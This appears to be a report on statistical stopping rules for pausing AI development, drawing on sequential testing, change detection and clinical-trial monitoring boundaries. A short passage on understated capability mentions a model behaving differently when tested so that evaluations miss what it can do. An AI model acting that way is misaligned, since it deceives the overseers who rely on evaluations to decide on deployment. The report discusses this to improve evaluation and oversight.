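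The lines are constant because the tester's situation depends only on the running total. Money already spent on testing can't be recovered, and the next run costs as much as the first and is just as informative. A tester with a total of 1.5 therefore faces the same choice after 10 runs as after 1,000, and has no reason to use a different line.

That reasoning requires independent observations from the same distribution, a constant cost per observation, and no deadline. The result also applies only when the model's true rate is one of the two in the hypotheses. If the true rate is 5 percent, the total has almost no trend in either direction, and the test takes about 60 runs on average and stops the model about 40 percent of the time.

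### What a deadline does to the lines

If the tester must decide by a certain run, backward induction finds the best rule by starting with the final decision and working back one step at a time.

Suppose the two kinds of error are equally bad, and let p be the probability that the model is the 10 percent kind. At the deadline, the tester stops the model if p is above 50 percent and clears it otherwise, so the two lines meet at 50 percent.

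When only one run is left, it is worth making only if its result could change the decision. A failure multiplies the odds by 5, which can lift p above 50 percent only if p starts above 17 percent. A clean run multiplies the odds by about 0.92, which can bring p below 50 percent only if p starts below 52 percent. If p is outside the range from 17 to 52 percent, the tester should decide at once, even if the run is free.

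The range between the stopping lines extends from almost zero to 70 percent with ten runs left, and from 4 to 54 percent with two left, so the lines converge as the test proceeds. A cost for each run narrows the range further.

Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a more general version in which the tester doesn't know when the deadline will come. They compared the same p at two successive moments. Between them, the total loss from deciding rises only by the loss from one run, while the total loss from continuing rises by at least that much, because the deadline is also nearer. If another run wasn't worth making at the earlier moment, it isn't worth making at the later one, so the range can only shrink or stay the same.

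Their proof assumes that the deadline does not become less imminent as time passes, and that missing it costs at least half as much as a wrong decision. If missing it is cheaper, the tester may prefer to run out of time, and the lines can move apart. If the deadline is equally likely to arrive at every step, the future always looks the same and the lines stay flat, though closer together than they would be without a deadline. (This is an exception to Frazier and Yu's further claim that the lines must eventually meet whenever the deadline is certain to come.)

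Converging lines don't necessarily favour release. If wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping it, the lines meet at a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, rather than 50 percent, so a tester who runs out of time should stop any model above 10 percent.

A deadline justifies deciding on weaker evidence only if the developer can't move it. A launch date the developer chose doesn't qualify, because the developer could postpone it and keep testing. Deciding when to pause is a separate problem for a developer that can pause only briefly.

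### When a system may become dangerous later

Wald's test assumes that the model is one kind or the other throughout. But a deployed system can change, for instance when its developer updates it or users discover a new way to misuse it. In the early 1960s, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied how to detect a change that happens at an unknown date. The tester wants to raise the alarm as soon as possible after the change while limiting the chance of raising it beforehand.

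In Shiryaev's basic version, the change has the same probability ρ of happening at each step. The tester tracks p, the probability that it has already happened. Before each new observation, p rises to

p + (1 − p) × ρ

to allow for a change in the meantime. The tester then updates p on the result, as in Wald's test.

Suppose the failure rate may jump from 2 to 10 percent, with a 1 percent chance of the jump before each run. After many clean runs, the probability p that the jump has happened settles at about 11 percent rather than zero, because the jump may have only just happened. Three failures in a row then raise p to 95 percent, and the third triggers an alarm set at 90 percent.

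*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) states that the best rule is to raise the alarm when p reaches a constant line, provided that the observations are independent, they follow one known distribution before the change and another after it, and the chance of a change is constant. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that setting the line at 1 − α keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α.

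A constant chance of a change, like the absence of a deadline in Wald's problem, makes the future look the same at every step. If a change becomes more likely over time, the tester needs to know more than p. *On the Wiener Disorder Problem* (2010) makes this point about the continuous-time version, where the tester must then track more than one number. A constant line remains nearly optimal in many of these harder cases, but the proofs apply as the permitted rate of false alarms approaches zero.

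### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Wald's test needs a stopping rule from the start, but testers often have none and look at the results whenever they like. This inflates the error rate of ordinary significance tests. Anytime-valid tests keep their error guarantee no matter when or why the tester stops. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes these tests as betting games.

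The tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a hypothesis. The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so the tester's expected wealth never exceeds 1. The probability that wealth is at least 20 at any given time is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher probability would by itself raise expected wealth above 1. Ville's inequality extends this to the whole history of the game, so the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The stopping line is therefore constant at 1/α.

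The hypothesis the tester bets against determines who is protected. A bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 2 percent multiplies the tester's wealth by 5 after a failure and by 0.92 after a clean run. If the stopping line is set at a wealth of 20, at most 5 percent of models with a 2 percent failure rate trigger a false alarm, so this bet protects the developer.

To protect the public, the tester bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 10 percent. A clean run now multiplies wealth by 1.09, and a failure divides it by 5. If the tester clears a model when wealth reaches 10, at most 10 percent of dangerous models with that failure rate will be cleared, and 28 clean runs in a row are enough to clear a model. If wealth stalls at 7 and the tester responds by lowering the line to 5, that limit rises to 20 percent.

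The guarantee therefore depends on not moving the line after seeing the results. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) adds that Ville's inequality "does not authorize us to change the later experiment". A tester can still adapt the next bet to past results, as long as that bet would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

Time pressure is one reason to adapt the bets. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) derives the best betting strategy for when a result is useful only if it comes soon enough. The bets change with the time left and the wealth so far, but the stopping line stays at 1/α. The test keeps a fixed limit on false alarms, so the deadline can pass without an answer. Frazier and Yu's lines move because their method minimises total loss and lets the error rate adjust.

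*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) notes that Wald-type tests, which are anytime-valid, are usually much less likely to detect a real effect than the best fixed-size test if the tester collects all the planned observations. Their advantage is that they need fewer observations on average.

### How well AI testing meets the conditions

The simplest use of a sequential test is to test one unchanging model on randomly chosen tasks. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied Wald's test to AI agents in online shopping, customer support and programming, and needed 78 percent fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presented a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine settings, the tool removed 57 to 97 percent of the planned trials and reached conclusions equivalent to those of the full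 runs. Both papers used ordinary benchmarks or business tasks, and neither tested for a catastrophic capability.

Stopping a test early is riskier when success is rare, since a model that completes an attack once in a hundred attempts may already be dangerous. When measured success falls below 1 percent, Pilditch's tool multiplies its uncertainty estimate by five, so it tests for longer. The nine main settings never activated this feature, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5 percent of the time, but Pilditch tested it separately.

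#### New models

Each new model breaks the assumption that observations are identically distributed, because it may fail at a different rate from the previous model. If a model passed after 27 clean runs, the count for its successor still starts at zero.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) show what a tester needs in order to learn from earlier observations when the underlying rate changes. They estimate the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure testers have not seen before, and stop testing when an upper bound on that probability falls below a constant line. With real coding-agent sessions and a line at 10 percent, testing took 3,045 sessions on average.

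That probability changes throughout the test, but it can only fall as the list of known failures grows. The method works because any upper limit established earlier therefore still applies. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the probability could change arbitrarily between observations. A sequence of new models is close to that case, since a more capable model may fail in ways that its predecessor could not.

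Several researchers therefore treat every change to a model as the start of a new test. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a modified model behaves differently from the original by more than a chosen tolerance, and can detect changes with hundreds of prompts. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change detection for deployed models, and warns that after a major shift testers may have to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them.

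Results from earlier models can still help testers choose questions for a new one. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses these results to predict which questions the new model will answer correctly, then uses the predictions to help choose which ones to ask.

Some thresholds require comparing different models, and a constant line is less informative when the measurement behind it changes. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research, set at five times an earlier rate of increase in a general capability score. They put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.3 times the earlier rate when compared with a model from two months before, and at 2.7 times when compared with Claude Opus 4.5, both below the line. But Anthropic had calculated the Mythos Preview score from its own selection of benchmarks and cautioned that it was not directly comparable with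 public scores.

Errors also add up across models. If each dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven passes is about 52 percent. A developer could limit the total to about 10 percent by allowing a 5 percent chance for the first model, 2.5 percent for the second, 1.25 percent for the third, and so on. In the failure-rate example, the first model would then need 35 clean runs in a row, the second 43 and the third 51. The line would stay constant during each test but get stricter with each new model, on a schedule the developer could publish beforehand.

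#### Understated capability

Sequential tests control errors that come from chance, but they don't correct an evaluation that consistently misses what a model can do, whether because testers used weak methods or because the model behaved differently when tested.

Suppose the tests in the failure-rate example reveal only half of the failures. A model with a true failure rate of 10 percent then appears to fail 5 percent of the time, and its chance of passing rises from about 10 percent to about 60 percent. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

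*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets auditors search for difficult cases by choosing each test based on earlier results. The method sometimes reached a firm conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Finding one failure mode is enough to show that a system isn't robust, but a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy is unlikely to find one. A pass certifies the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists, which is hard to establish for a model that may be hiding an ability.

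#### Changing the pass line after seeing the results

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well language models know Australian clinical policy, raised its pass line from 90 to 95 percent after early results were known. The change made it easier to conclude that models fail. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, a score of 92.7 percent with an interval from 87.1 to 96.0 percent. That interval includes both pass lines, so the verdict for this model was undecided under either one.

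*AusClinBench* lists the change as a limitation. A stricter line may well be right for medicine, but readers can no longer rely on the original rule's error rate. A developer that wants a different line can avoid this problem by applying it only to models it hasn't tested yet.

#### Harms that testers cannot sample

Some harms are too rare to detect by sampling. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If a single failure could kill millions of people, even that rate may be far too high. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm when an event too unlikely to detect could do unlimited damage.

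Testers also cannot measure the danger directly by letting a model help with a real biological attack. They use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and someone must judge how performance on the substitute relates to the real danger. A stopping boundary controls the chance of error in measuring performance on the substitute. If the judgement about how that performance relates to the danger is wrong, a model can pass a test with no statistical error and still be above the threshold.

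## Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medical researchers often have to decide, partway through a trial, whether a treatment is harmful enough to stop the trial. Wald's test allows that decision after every observation, but the experts who supervise a trial usually meet only once or twice a year. Statisticians have therefore developed boundaries for trials in which the data are checked only a few times. Many of these boundaries become easier to cross as the trial goes on, following a rule that the researchers fix before it starts.

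### The cost of looking more than once

Suppose researchers compare a placebo with a drug that does nothing. They divide the difference between the groups by its standard error to get a z-score. If they analyse the data once, at the end, chance alone takes the z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction 5 percent of the time. If they check at five evenly spaced points and stop the first time the score passes 1.96, they will wrongly find an effect 14.2 percent of the time, according to the University of Washington's lecture notes *Interim Monitoring* (2023). With ten checks the figure rises to 19.3 percent, and with unlimited checks a false positive is eventually certain.

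Five separate trials would produce at least one false positive 22.6 percent of the time. Five looks at one trial produce a false positive less often because each look reuses the earlier data. If one look uses a fraction s of the planned data and a later look uses a larger fraction t, their z-scores have a correlation of √(s ÷ t). For five equally spaced looks, the correlation is 0.71 between the first and second and 0.89 between the fourth and fifth. Statisticians use these correlations to calculate how far to raise the stopping threshold.

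### Three boundaries for five looks

Stuart Pocock's 1977 method raises the stopping threshold by the same amount at every analysis. For five analyses, the threshold is set at ±2.41 so that, if the drug does nothing, the chance of any of the five z-scores falling outside that range is 5 percent.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 to put the constant line on the running total of the evidence instead. At look i of five, that total is the z-score multiplied by √(i ÷ 5), so it equals the z-score at the last look. A constant line of 2.04 on the total keeps the overall error at 5 percent. The equivalent line for the z-score is 2.04 × √(5 ÷ i), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

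The Haybittle–Peto method is the simplest. It demands a z-score of 3 at every early look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end.

| Look | Share of data gathered | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

The boundaries in the Haybittle–Peto column hold the error rate only approximately at 5 percent, and versions of the method differ. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives a boundary of 3.5 for the early looks. A corrected version sets a one-sided significance level of 0.001 at each early look and reduces the level at the final look by the amount the early looks have used.

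Pocock's stopping boundary is constant on the z-score scale, while O'Brien and Fleming's is constant on the scale of the running total. Each boundary changes over the course of the trial when plotted on the other's scale. Similarly, a fixed risk tolerance can produce a capability threshold that changes over time.

The shape of the boundary affects how many patients a trial needs. In an example from the University of Washington notes, a trial with no early looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien–Fleming type of boundary and 195 under a Pocock type. Pocock's high final threshold also produces results that doctors find hard to accept, such as a completed trial with a z-score of 2.2 that counts as negative. Pocock has recommended against using the method.

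Haybittle–Peto has a logical flaw. Suppose the z-score is 2.5 at the fourth of five looks and 2.0 at the fifth. The running total has fallen from 2.24 to 2.0, so the last fifth of the data pointed against the drug. Yet the trial continues at the fourth look and declares success at the fifth. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is the steepest falling one that avoids this, because it is constant on the scale of the running total, so the total has to rise to cross it.

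### Alpha spending

All three methods assume that researchers know how many looks there will be, and two of them assume even spacing. In practice, supervisors meet when their schedules allow. DeMets and Lan trace the solution to the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol in 3,837 patients around 1980. Its monitoring board planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming lines and stopped the trial after the sixth, when the z-score of 2.82 exceeded the line of 2.23. Critics pointed out that the meetings hadn't fallen at equal intervals of information. It was also unclear what line would have applied if the board had called an extra meeting.

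In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed fixing a function instead of a list of lines. The function sets how much of the permitted false-positive rate, known as alpha, researchers may have used by the time they have gathered a given fraction of the planned information. In a survival trial, the information is the number of deaths rather than the number of patients. At each look, the statistician calculates the line that brings the total alpha used to the amount the function allows.

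The most popular function for a one-sided test at 2.5 percent is

alpha used by fraction t = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24 ÷ √t)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a trial expects 200 deaths and its board happens to meet after 58, after 110 and at the end.

| Deaths so far | Fraction of information | Alpha used so far | Line for the z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 29% | 0.003% | 4.00 |
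| 110 | 55% | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 200 | 100% | 2.5% | 1.97 |

Nobody could have written down the boundary of 4.00 before the trial, because nobody knew the board would meet at the 58th death. But anyone with the function can check it afterwards. The boundary depends on how much evidence has arrived, not on what that evidence shows.

That protection weakens if the board schedules extra meetings because the results look exciting. DeMets and Lan report that someone determined to abuse a spending function could double the error rate. With the common smooth functions, though, deliberate manipulation raised the error rate no more than could reasonably happen by accident. A rule for moving a threshold can leave some choices open and still be hard to exploit, provided someone has worked out the worst those choices could do.

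### Benefit, futility and harm

Trials can have up to three kinds of boundary, and each guards against a different mistake.

- A benefit boundary limits the chance of declaring a useless drug effective. This is a false positive, or type I error.
- A futility boundary ends a trial that is unlikely to succeed. It limits the chance of giving up on a drug that works, which is a false negative, or type II error.
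- A harm boundary usually limits the chance of declaring a harmless drug harmful, so it too controls a false positive, in the opposite direction.

*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes a separate "beta-spending" function for futility, which rations false negatives as alpha spending rations false positives. Researchers often make the futility line non-binding. They calculate the benefit line as though the futility line did not exist, so the board can ignore a futility signal without raising the false-positive rate (*Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards*, 2023).

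A pause threshold is closest to a harm boundary, and it would be a mistake to copy the O'Brien–Fleming shape for one without an argument. That shape suits a benefit boundary because it requires few extra patients and a result strong enough to cross it early is likely to persuade doctors. It also guards against misleading early data, when events are few and the first patients may not be typical. Only the concern about misleading data applies equally to harm, where it must be weighed against the duty to protect the people still taking the drug.

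Pocock's boundary is much more likely than O'Brien and Fleming's to detect harm early in a trial. Suppose a drug does enough harm that a single analysis at the end would detect it 90 percent of the time. At the first of five analyses, Pocock's boundary would detect the harm about 17 percent of the time and O'Brien and Fleming's about 0.1 percent. At the second, O'Brien and Fleming's would still detect it only about 12 percent of the time. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months might never reach the later analyses, when a boundary like O'Brien and Fleming's becomes low enough to cross.

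Setting a harm boundary by its false-alarm rate mainly protects the drug from being wrongly judged harmful, just as limiting false alarms in AI testing mainly protects the developer. The chance of missing real harm then depends on the size of the trial and the size of the effect.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Patients with these irregular beats were more likely to die, so doctors widely believed that the drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with placebo and planned to enrol 4,400 patients.

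The investigators were so confident the treatment would help that they designed the trial to test only for benefit. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the monitoring board tightened the standard for benefit and added a boundary for harm at the same level, a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm. The board called the harm boundary advisory because it did not want to be bound by it. The spending function, which spreads the allowed chance of a false alarm over the course of a trial, let that chance grow in proportion to the information gathered, up to 1.25 percent, and kept the other 1.25 percent for the end.

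In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The z-score was −3.43, beyond the −3.22 where the spending function would have put the harm line. The board decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was taking the drugs, because only about 5 percent of the expected events had occurred, and it chose not to find out which group was which.

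DeMets and Friedman add a detail that makes this decision harder to judge. After the trial's staff collected late reports, the September count became 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial at once, its evidence for stopping would have weakened within weeks.

Trial staff kept updating the figures each month and warned the sponsor in January 1989 that the gap between the groups had grown. By the board's meeting in April, 48 events had occurred, 35 of them in the group taking the drugs. The board had by then cut its estimate of the final number of events from 425 to 300, so the trial had about 16 percent of its expected events. The z-score was −3.22, past the stopping boundary of −2.97.

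The board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide only after several checks. The trial's staff had tested the pills for mislabelling, and the board had checked that the groups were similar at the start and that the harm appeared across different kinds of patient. Fifty-six patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 on the matching placebos. An O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function at the same 2.5 percent level would have put the line at about −5.5, and the trial would not have crossed it.

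Moricizine continued in a second trial because there had been few events and the results slightly favoured the drug. The board allowed a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for harm this time and kept 2.5 percent for benefit. It also added a placebo group to the two-week period in which patients first received the drug. By April 1991, that period had produced 12 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The results had not crossed the boundary for harm, and the board voted to continue for three months. In July the count was 15 to 3, the chance of the main trial showing a benefit had fallen below 10 percent, and the board recommended stopping.

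The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors could measure, but they also killed patients. AI evaluations that measure a substitute for the real danger can fail in the same way.

### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormone therapy prevents chronic disease after menopause. One of its trials gave 16,608 women either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo and was due to last about eight and a half years. The treatment might prevent some diseases and cause others, so the board could not rely on a single outcome to decide whether to stop the trial.

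Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, describe an unusual way of preparing for the decision to stop a trial. The trial's statisticians invented sets of interim results and asked each board member whether they would stop, continue or be undecided. They then wrote statistical rules that matched the members' judgements. An AI company could do the same with made-up evaluation results, to find out whether its decision makers agree on what "sufficient" means before a real model is at stake.

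The resulting rule was easier to trigger for harm than for benefit because it allowed a 10 percent error level for harm and 5 percent for benefit. It used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for 15 half-yearly reviews of the data. The board would consider stopping for harm if the result for one disease crossed its boundary and a "global index", which counted each woman's first serious event of any listed kind, also had a z-score below −1, in the direction of harm.

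The designers expected the hormones to take years to act, so their main statistic gave little weight to early differences. They were wrong about heart disease, which 43 women on hormones and 23 on placebo developed in the first year. After another trial reported early heart risks in 1998, the board also asked to see unweighted figures. By early 2000 the unweighted figures suggested raised risks of heart disease, stroke and blood clots in the lungs, but no disease had crossed its stopping boundary. The board let the trial continue and told all participants about the risks that year and again in 2001.

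In data up to February 2002, the breast cancer statistic reached −3.19, past its stopping boundary of −2.32, and the global index stood at −1.62. Statisticians ran an unscheduled analysis with two more months of data, which gave −2.92 for breast cancer. On 31 May the board recommended stopping the trial, and the director of the sponsoring institute accepted.

*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports that for every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were 8 more breast cancers, 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more lung clots, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Overall mortality did not differ.

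The decision depended on the weighting, without which the February breast cancer score would have been −2.05, short of the stopping boundary. The designers had put the weighting in the original plan years earlier, so nobody could accuse the board of choosing it to get a particular result. It still caused trouble, because the published report emphasised the simpler unweighted estimate and some critics doubted that the breast cancer finding was real.

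A companion trial of estrogen alone ended without crossing any stopping boundary. In November 2003 its stroke score was −2.54, which had not reached the boundary of −2.79, the global index was neutral, and the board could not agree whether to continue. The sponsor convened another committee and stopped the trial in February 2004, citing the stroke risk and the lack of any benefit to the heart.

In 1988 the CAST board continued its trial after the harm statistic had passed the stopping boundary, whereas the sponsor of the estrogen trial stopped before reaching a boundary. If a pause threshold for AI allowed the same discretion, stopping early would delay development, while continuing past the threshold can remove the protection it was meant to give.

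### Why results look extreme when a trial stops

Trials that stop on a striking result overestimate the treatment's effect on average, because they tend to stop when chance has inflated it. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates a treatment whose true effect is 0.35. Trials that crossed a Pocock boundary at one of ten looks at the data showed an average effect of 0.53.

In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. The relative risk in the trials stopped early was, on average, 0.71 times that in the others. If the full-length trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20 percent, a trial stopped early would typically report a cut of about 43 percent. The gap was widest when the trials stopped early had fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule made no clear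 difference.

Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, because removing the trials that stopped early leaves the ones that happened to have weaker results. In the simulation, the trials that never crossed the stopping boundary averaged 0.23, which is also wrong. The true effect lies between the two groups' averages, so 0.71 probably overstates how much stopping early exaggerates the effect.

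The same selection affects trials stopped for harm, and it would affect AI models too. A model that triggers a pause with an alarming score will, on average, score somewhat better when its developer retests it, even if nothing has changed. A developer that adds safeguards during the pause therefore needs to retest the original version alongside the new one to tell how much of any improvement came from the safeguards.

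### Dose escalation

CAST and the Women's Health Initiative compared treatments at doses that had already been chosen. The first human trials of a cancer drug are more like AI scaling, because researchers begin with a low dose and repeatedly decide whether it is safe to go higher.

Under the traditional rule, doctors treat three patients at a time. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and escalation continues only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, escalation stops. This rule never changes, and it doesn't use results from other doses. If a dose causes severe side effects in half of patients, the rule would still allow a higher dose about 17 percent of the time.

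James Babb, André Rogatko and Shelemyahu Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control in 1998. Researchers choose a target rate of toxicity, such as severe side effects in a third of patients, and define the maximum tolerated dose as the dose that produces that rate. They then use a statistical model and the results from all doses so far to estimate the probability that each dose exceeds the maximum. The next patient receives the highest dose for which that probability is no greater than a set limit, often 25 percent.

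Suppose the model's best estimate of the maximum tolerated dose is 100 mg, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 30 mg. A 25 percent limit allows about 80 mg. If data from more patients shrink the standard deviation to 10 mg without changing the estimate, the same limit allows about 93 mg. The allowed dose rises because the researchers know more, while the target and the limit stay the same.

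Many trials also raise the limit itself, commonly from 25 percent to 50 percent in steps of 5 points. At 50 percent, the patient gets the median estimate, which is 100 mg in this example. Raising the limit need not mean tolerating more harm, because the size of the likely overdose matters as well as its probability. Counting cases without an overdose as zero, the expected excess is about 4.5 mg under the 25 percent limit with the wide uncertainty, and about 4 mg under the 50 percent limit with the narrow one. The looser limit therefore leaves patients with roughly the same expected excess dose, provided that the uncertainty really has shrunk.

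Graham Wheeler, Michael Sweeting and Adrian Mander pointed out in 2017 that some schedules that raise a limit based only on the number of patients can recommend a higher dose immediately after a patient has had a severe reaction. They proposed a limit that depends on the reactions observed, which prevents this. In the terms used for pause thresholds, they replaced a scheduled threshold with an evidence-driven one.

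For AI, the target toxicity corresponds to risk tolerance, the overdose limit to the standard of evidence, and the dose to capability. The comparison supports keeping the risk tolerance fixed while letting the permitted capability rise as evidence accumulates. It supports relaxing the standard of evidence less strongly. Relaxing it works in cancer trials because results at 60 and 80 mg narrow the uncertainty about 90 mg, and because a slight overdose usually does only slightly more harm. It isn't safe to assume that results from earlier AI models narrow the uncertainty about the next one in the same way, or that slightly exceeding the capability limit would do only slightly more harm.

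### Who decides, and what they may change

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who review results during a trial and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. The University of Washington notes describe a typical committee as three to nine outsiders, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. The committee sees results that the people running the study do not. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows the committee's advice.

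US law seldom requires this arrangement. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials FDA Draft Guidance Released* (2024), Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is meant to help sponsors decide when else a committee would be useful. It is not binding, and once final it will replace guidance from 2006. The independence of monitoring boards therefore depends largely on professional custom.

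Regulators are also revising their advice on changing a trial while it runs. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, is a draft guideline from the international council that harmonises drug regulation. FDA published it for comment in the United States that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked "Not for implementation". According to Eglovitch's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* (2025), the draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" as data accumulate. A sponsor can enlarge a trial or drop a dose in response to interim results, but must write the plan for doing so beforehand.

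Unplanned changes still happen, and the Women's Health Initiative board judged them sensibly. It accepted the unweighted statistics because participants' safety was at stake and part of the reason for the change came from another trial. It rejected proposals to redefine the monitored outcomes because the case for them came mainly from the trial's own results, and the new definitions would have raised the chance of a false positive.

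AI companies rarely have this separation. The same organisation usually builds the model, runs the tests, sees the scores and decides whether to revise the threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is internal, and Anthropic's outside reviewers examine reports the company has written. A body closer to a trial's monitoring board would receive the raw evaluation results before the company's leadership did and give its advice before anyone could propose a new threshold.

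### Differences between a trial and a series of AI models

Alpha spending requires a known total amount of information. A developer that plans 500 test runs on one model has such a total and could use a spending function without modification. It has no such total for a series of models, because nobody knows how many will follow. The total can be uncertain even within a single trial. In CAST, the same 48 events were 11 percent of the information under the board's original estimate and 16 percent under the revised one. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem because they need no planned end. A developer could also ration a total risk budget across its models.

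*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that group-sequential tests also typically treat the z-scores as normally distributed, with correlations that depend on the information gathered at each look. That assumption works for a trial with hundreds of heart attacks, but not for an AI test with two successful attacks in ten attempts, where testers need exact calculations for small counts.

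Trials also have a comparison group. The 22 events recorded in CAST by September 1988 would have meant little if the board had not known that 19 were in one group. Some AI studies can create a similar comparison by randomly assigning volunteers to attempt a laboratory task with or without a model's help. These studies can use harm boundaries almost unchanged, counting better performance with the model as the harm. But nobody can randomise whole societies to have or not have a powerful AI system. A trial's board can also stop the trial after some deaths to prevent many more, whereas for the gravest AI risks, the first event might be the catastrophe that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

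Finally, the treatment in a trial stays the same. Encainide was the same drug in 1989 as in 1987, so the board could combine two years of results. A developer that changes its model partway through testing has to start collecting results again. CAST suggests a way to handle a successor model. Moricizine was pharmacologically different from the other two drugs, so the board gave it a new trial and did not assume that it was dangerous. But the board also made the boundary for harm easier to cross and watched the first two weeks of treatment, when the harm appeared, much more closely.

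## How information still to come should shift the threshold

A statistical boundary marks the point at which the evidence in hand is strong enough to act on. A developer near a pause threshold can often wait instead for evidence that doesn't exist yet. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s and find that the acceptable level of risk depends partly on how much there is still to learn.

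### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, for instance by building a dam that floods a valley. Nobody can undo the flooding, but a planner who leaves the valley alone can still build the dam later, after learning more about what the valley is worth. Building now removes the chance to choose later, a loss that comparing today's expected costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry similarly showed that year that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

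Option value is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. It exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building now has an expected value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the investor should wait even though building now would make money on average.

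### A two-period example

Suppose that releasing a model yields +10 if it is safe and −40 if it is dangerous, and that nobody can reverse the release. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 10 − 50p,

which is positive when p is below 20 percent. If there is nothing to learn, 20 percent is the right line.

Now suppose that waiting one period would reveal whether the model is safe, and that payoffs next period are worth 0.9 times as much as payoffs today. A developer that waits will release the model only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − p), or 9 − 9p. Releasing now is better only if 10 − 50p is greater than 9 − 9p, which means p is below 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent.

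A real test would be less reliable. If it catches half of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, waiting is worth

0.9 × [10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p ÷ 2] = 9 − 27p,

and the line is 1 in 23, or about 4.3 percent.

| What the developer would learn by waiting | Release now if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The result of a test that catches a tenth of dangerous models | 11.6% |
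| The result of a test that catches half, but also flags a tenth of safe models | 7.9% |
| The result of a test that catches half, with no false alarms | 4.3% |
| The truth | 2.4% |

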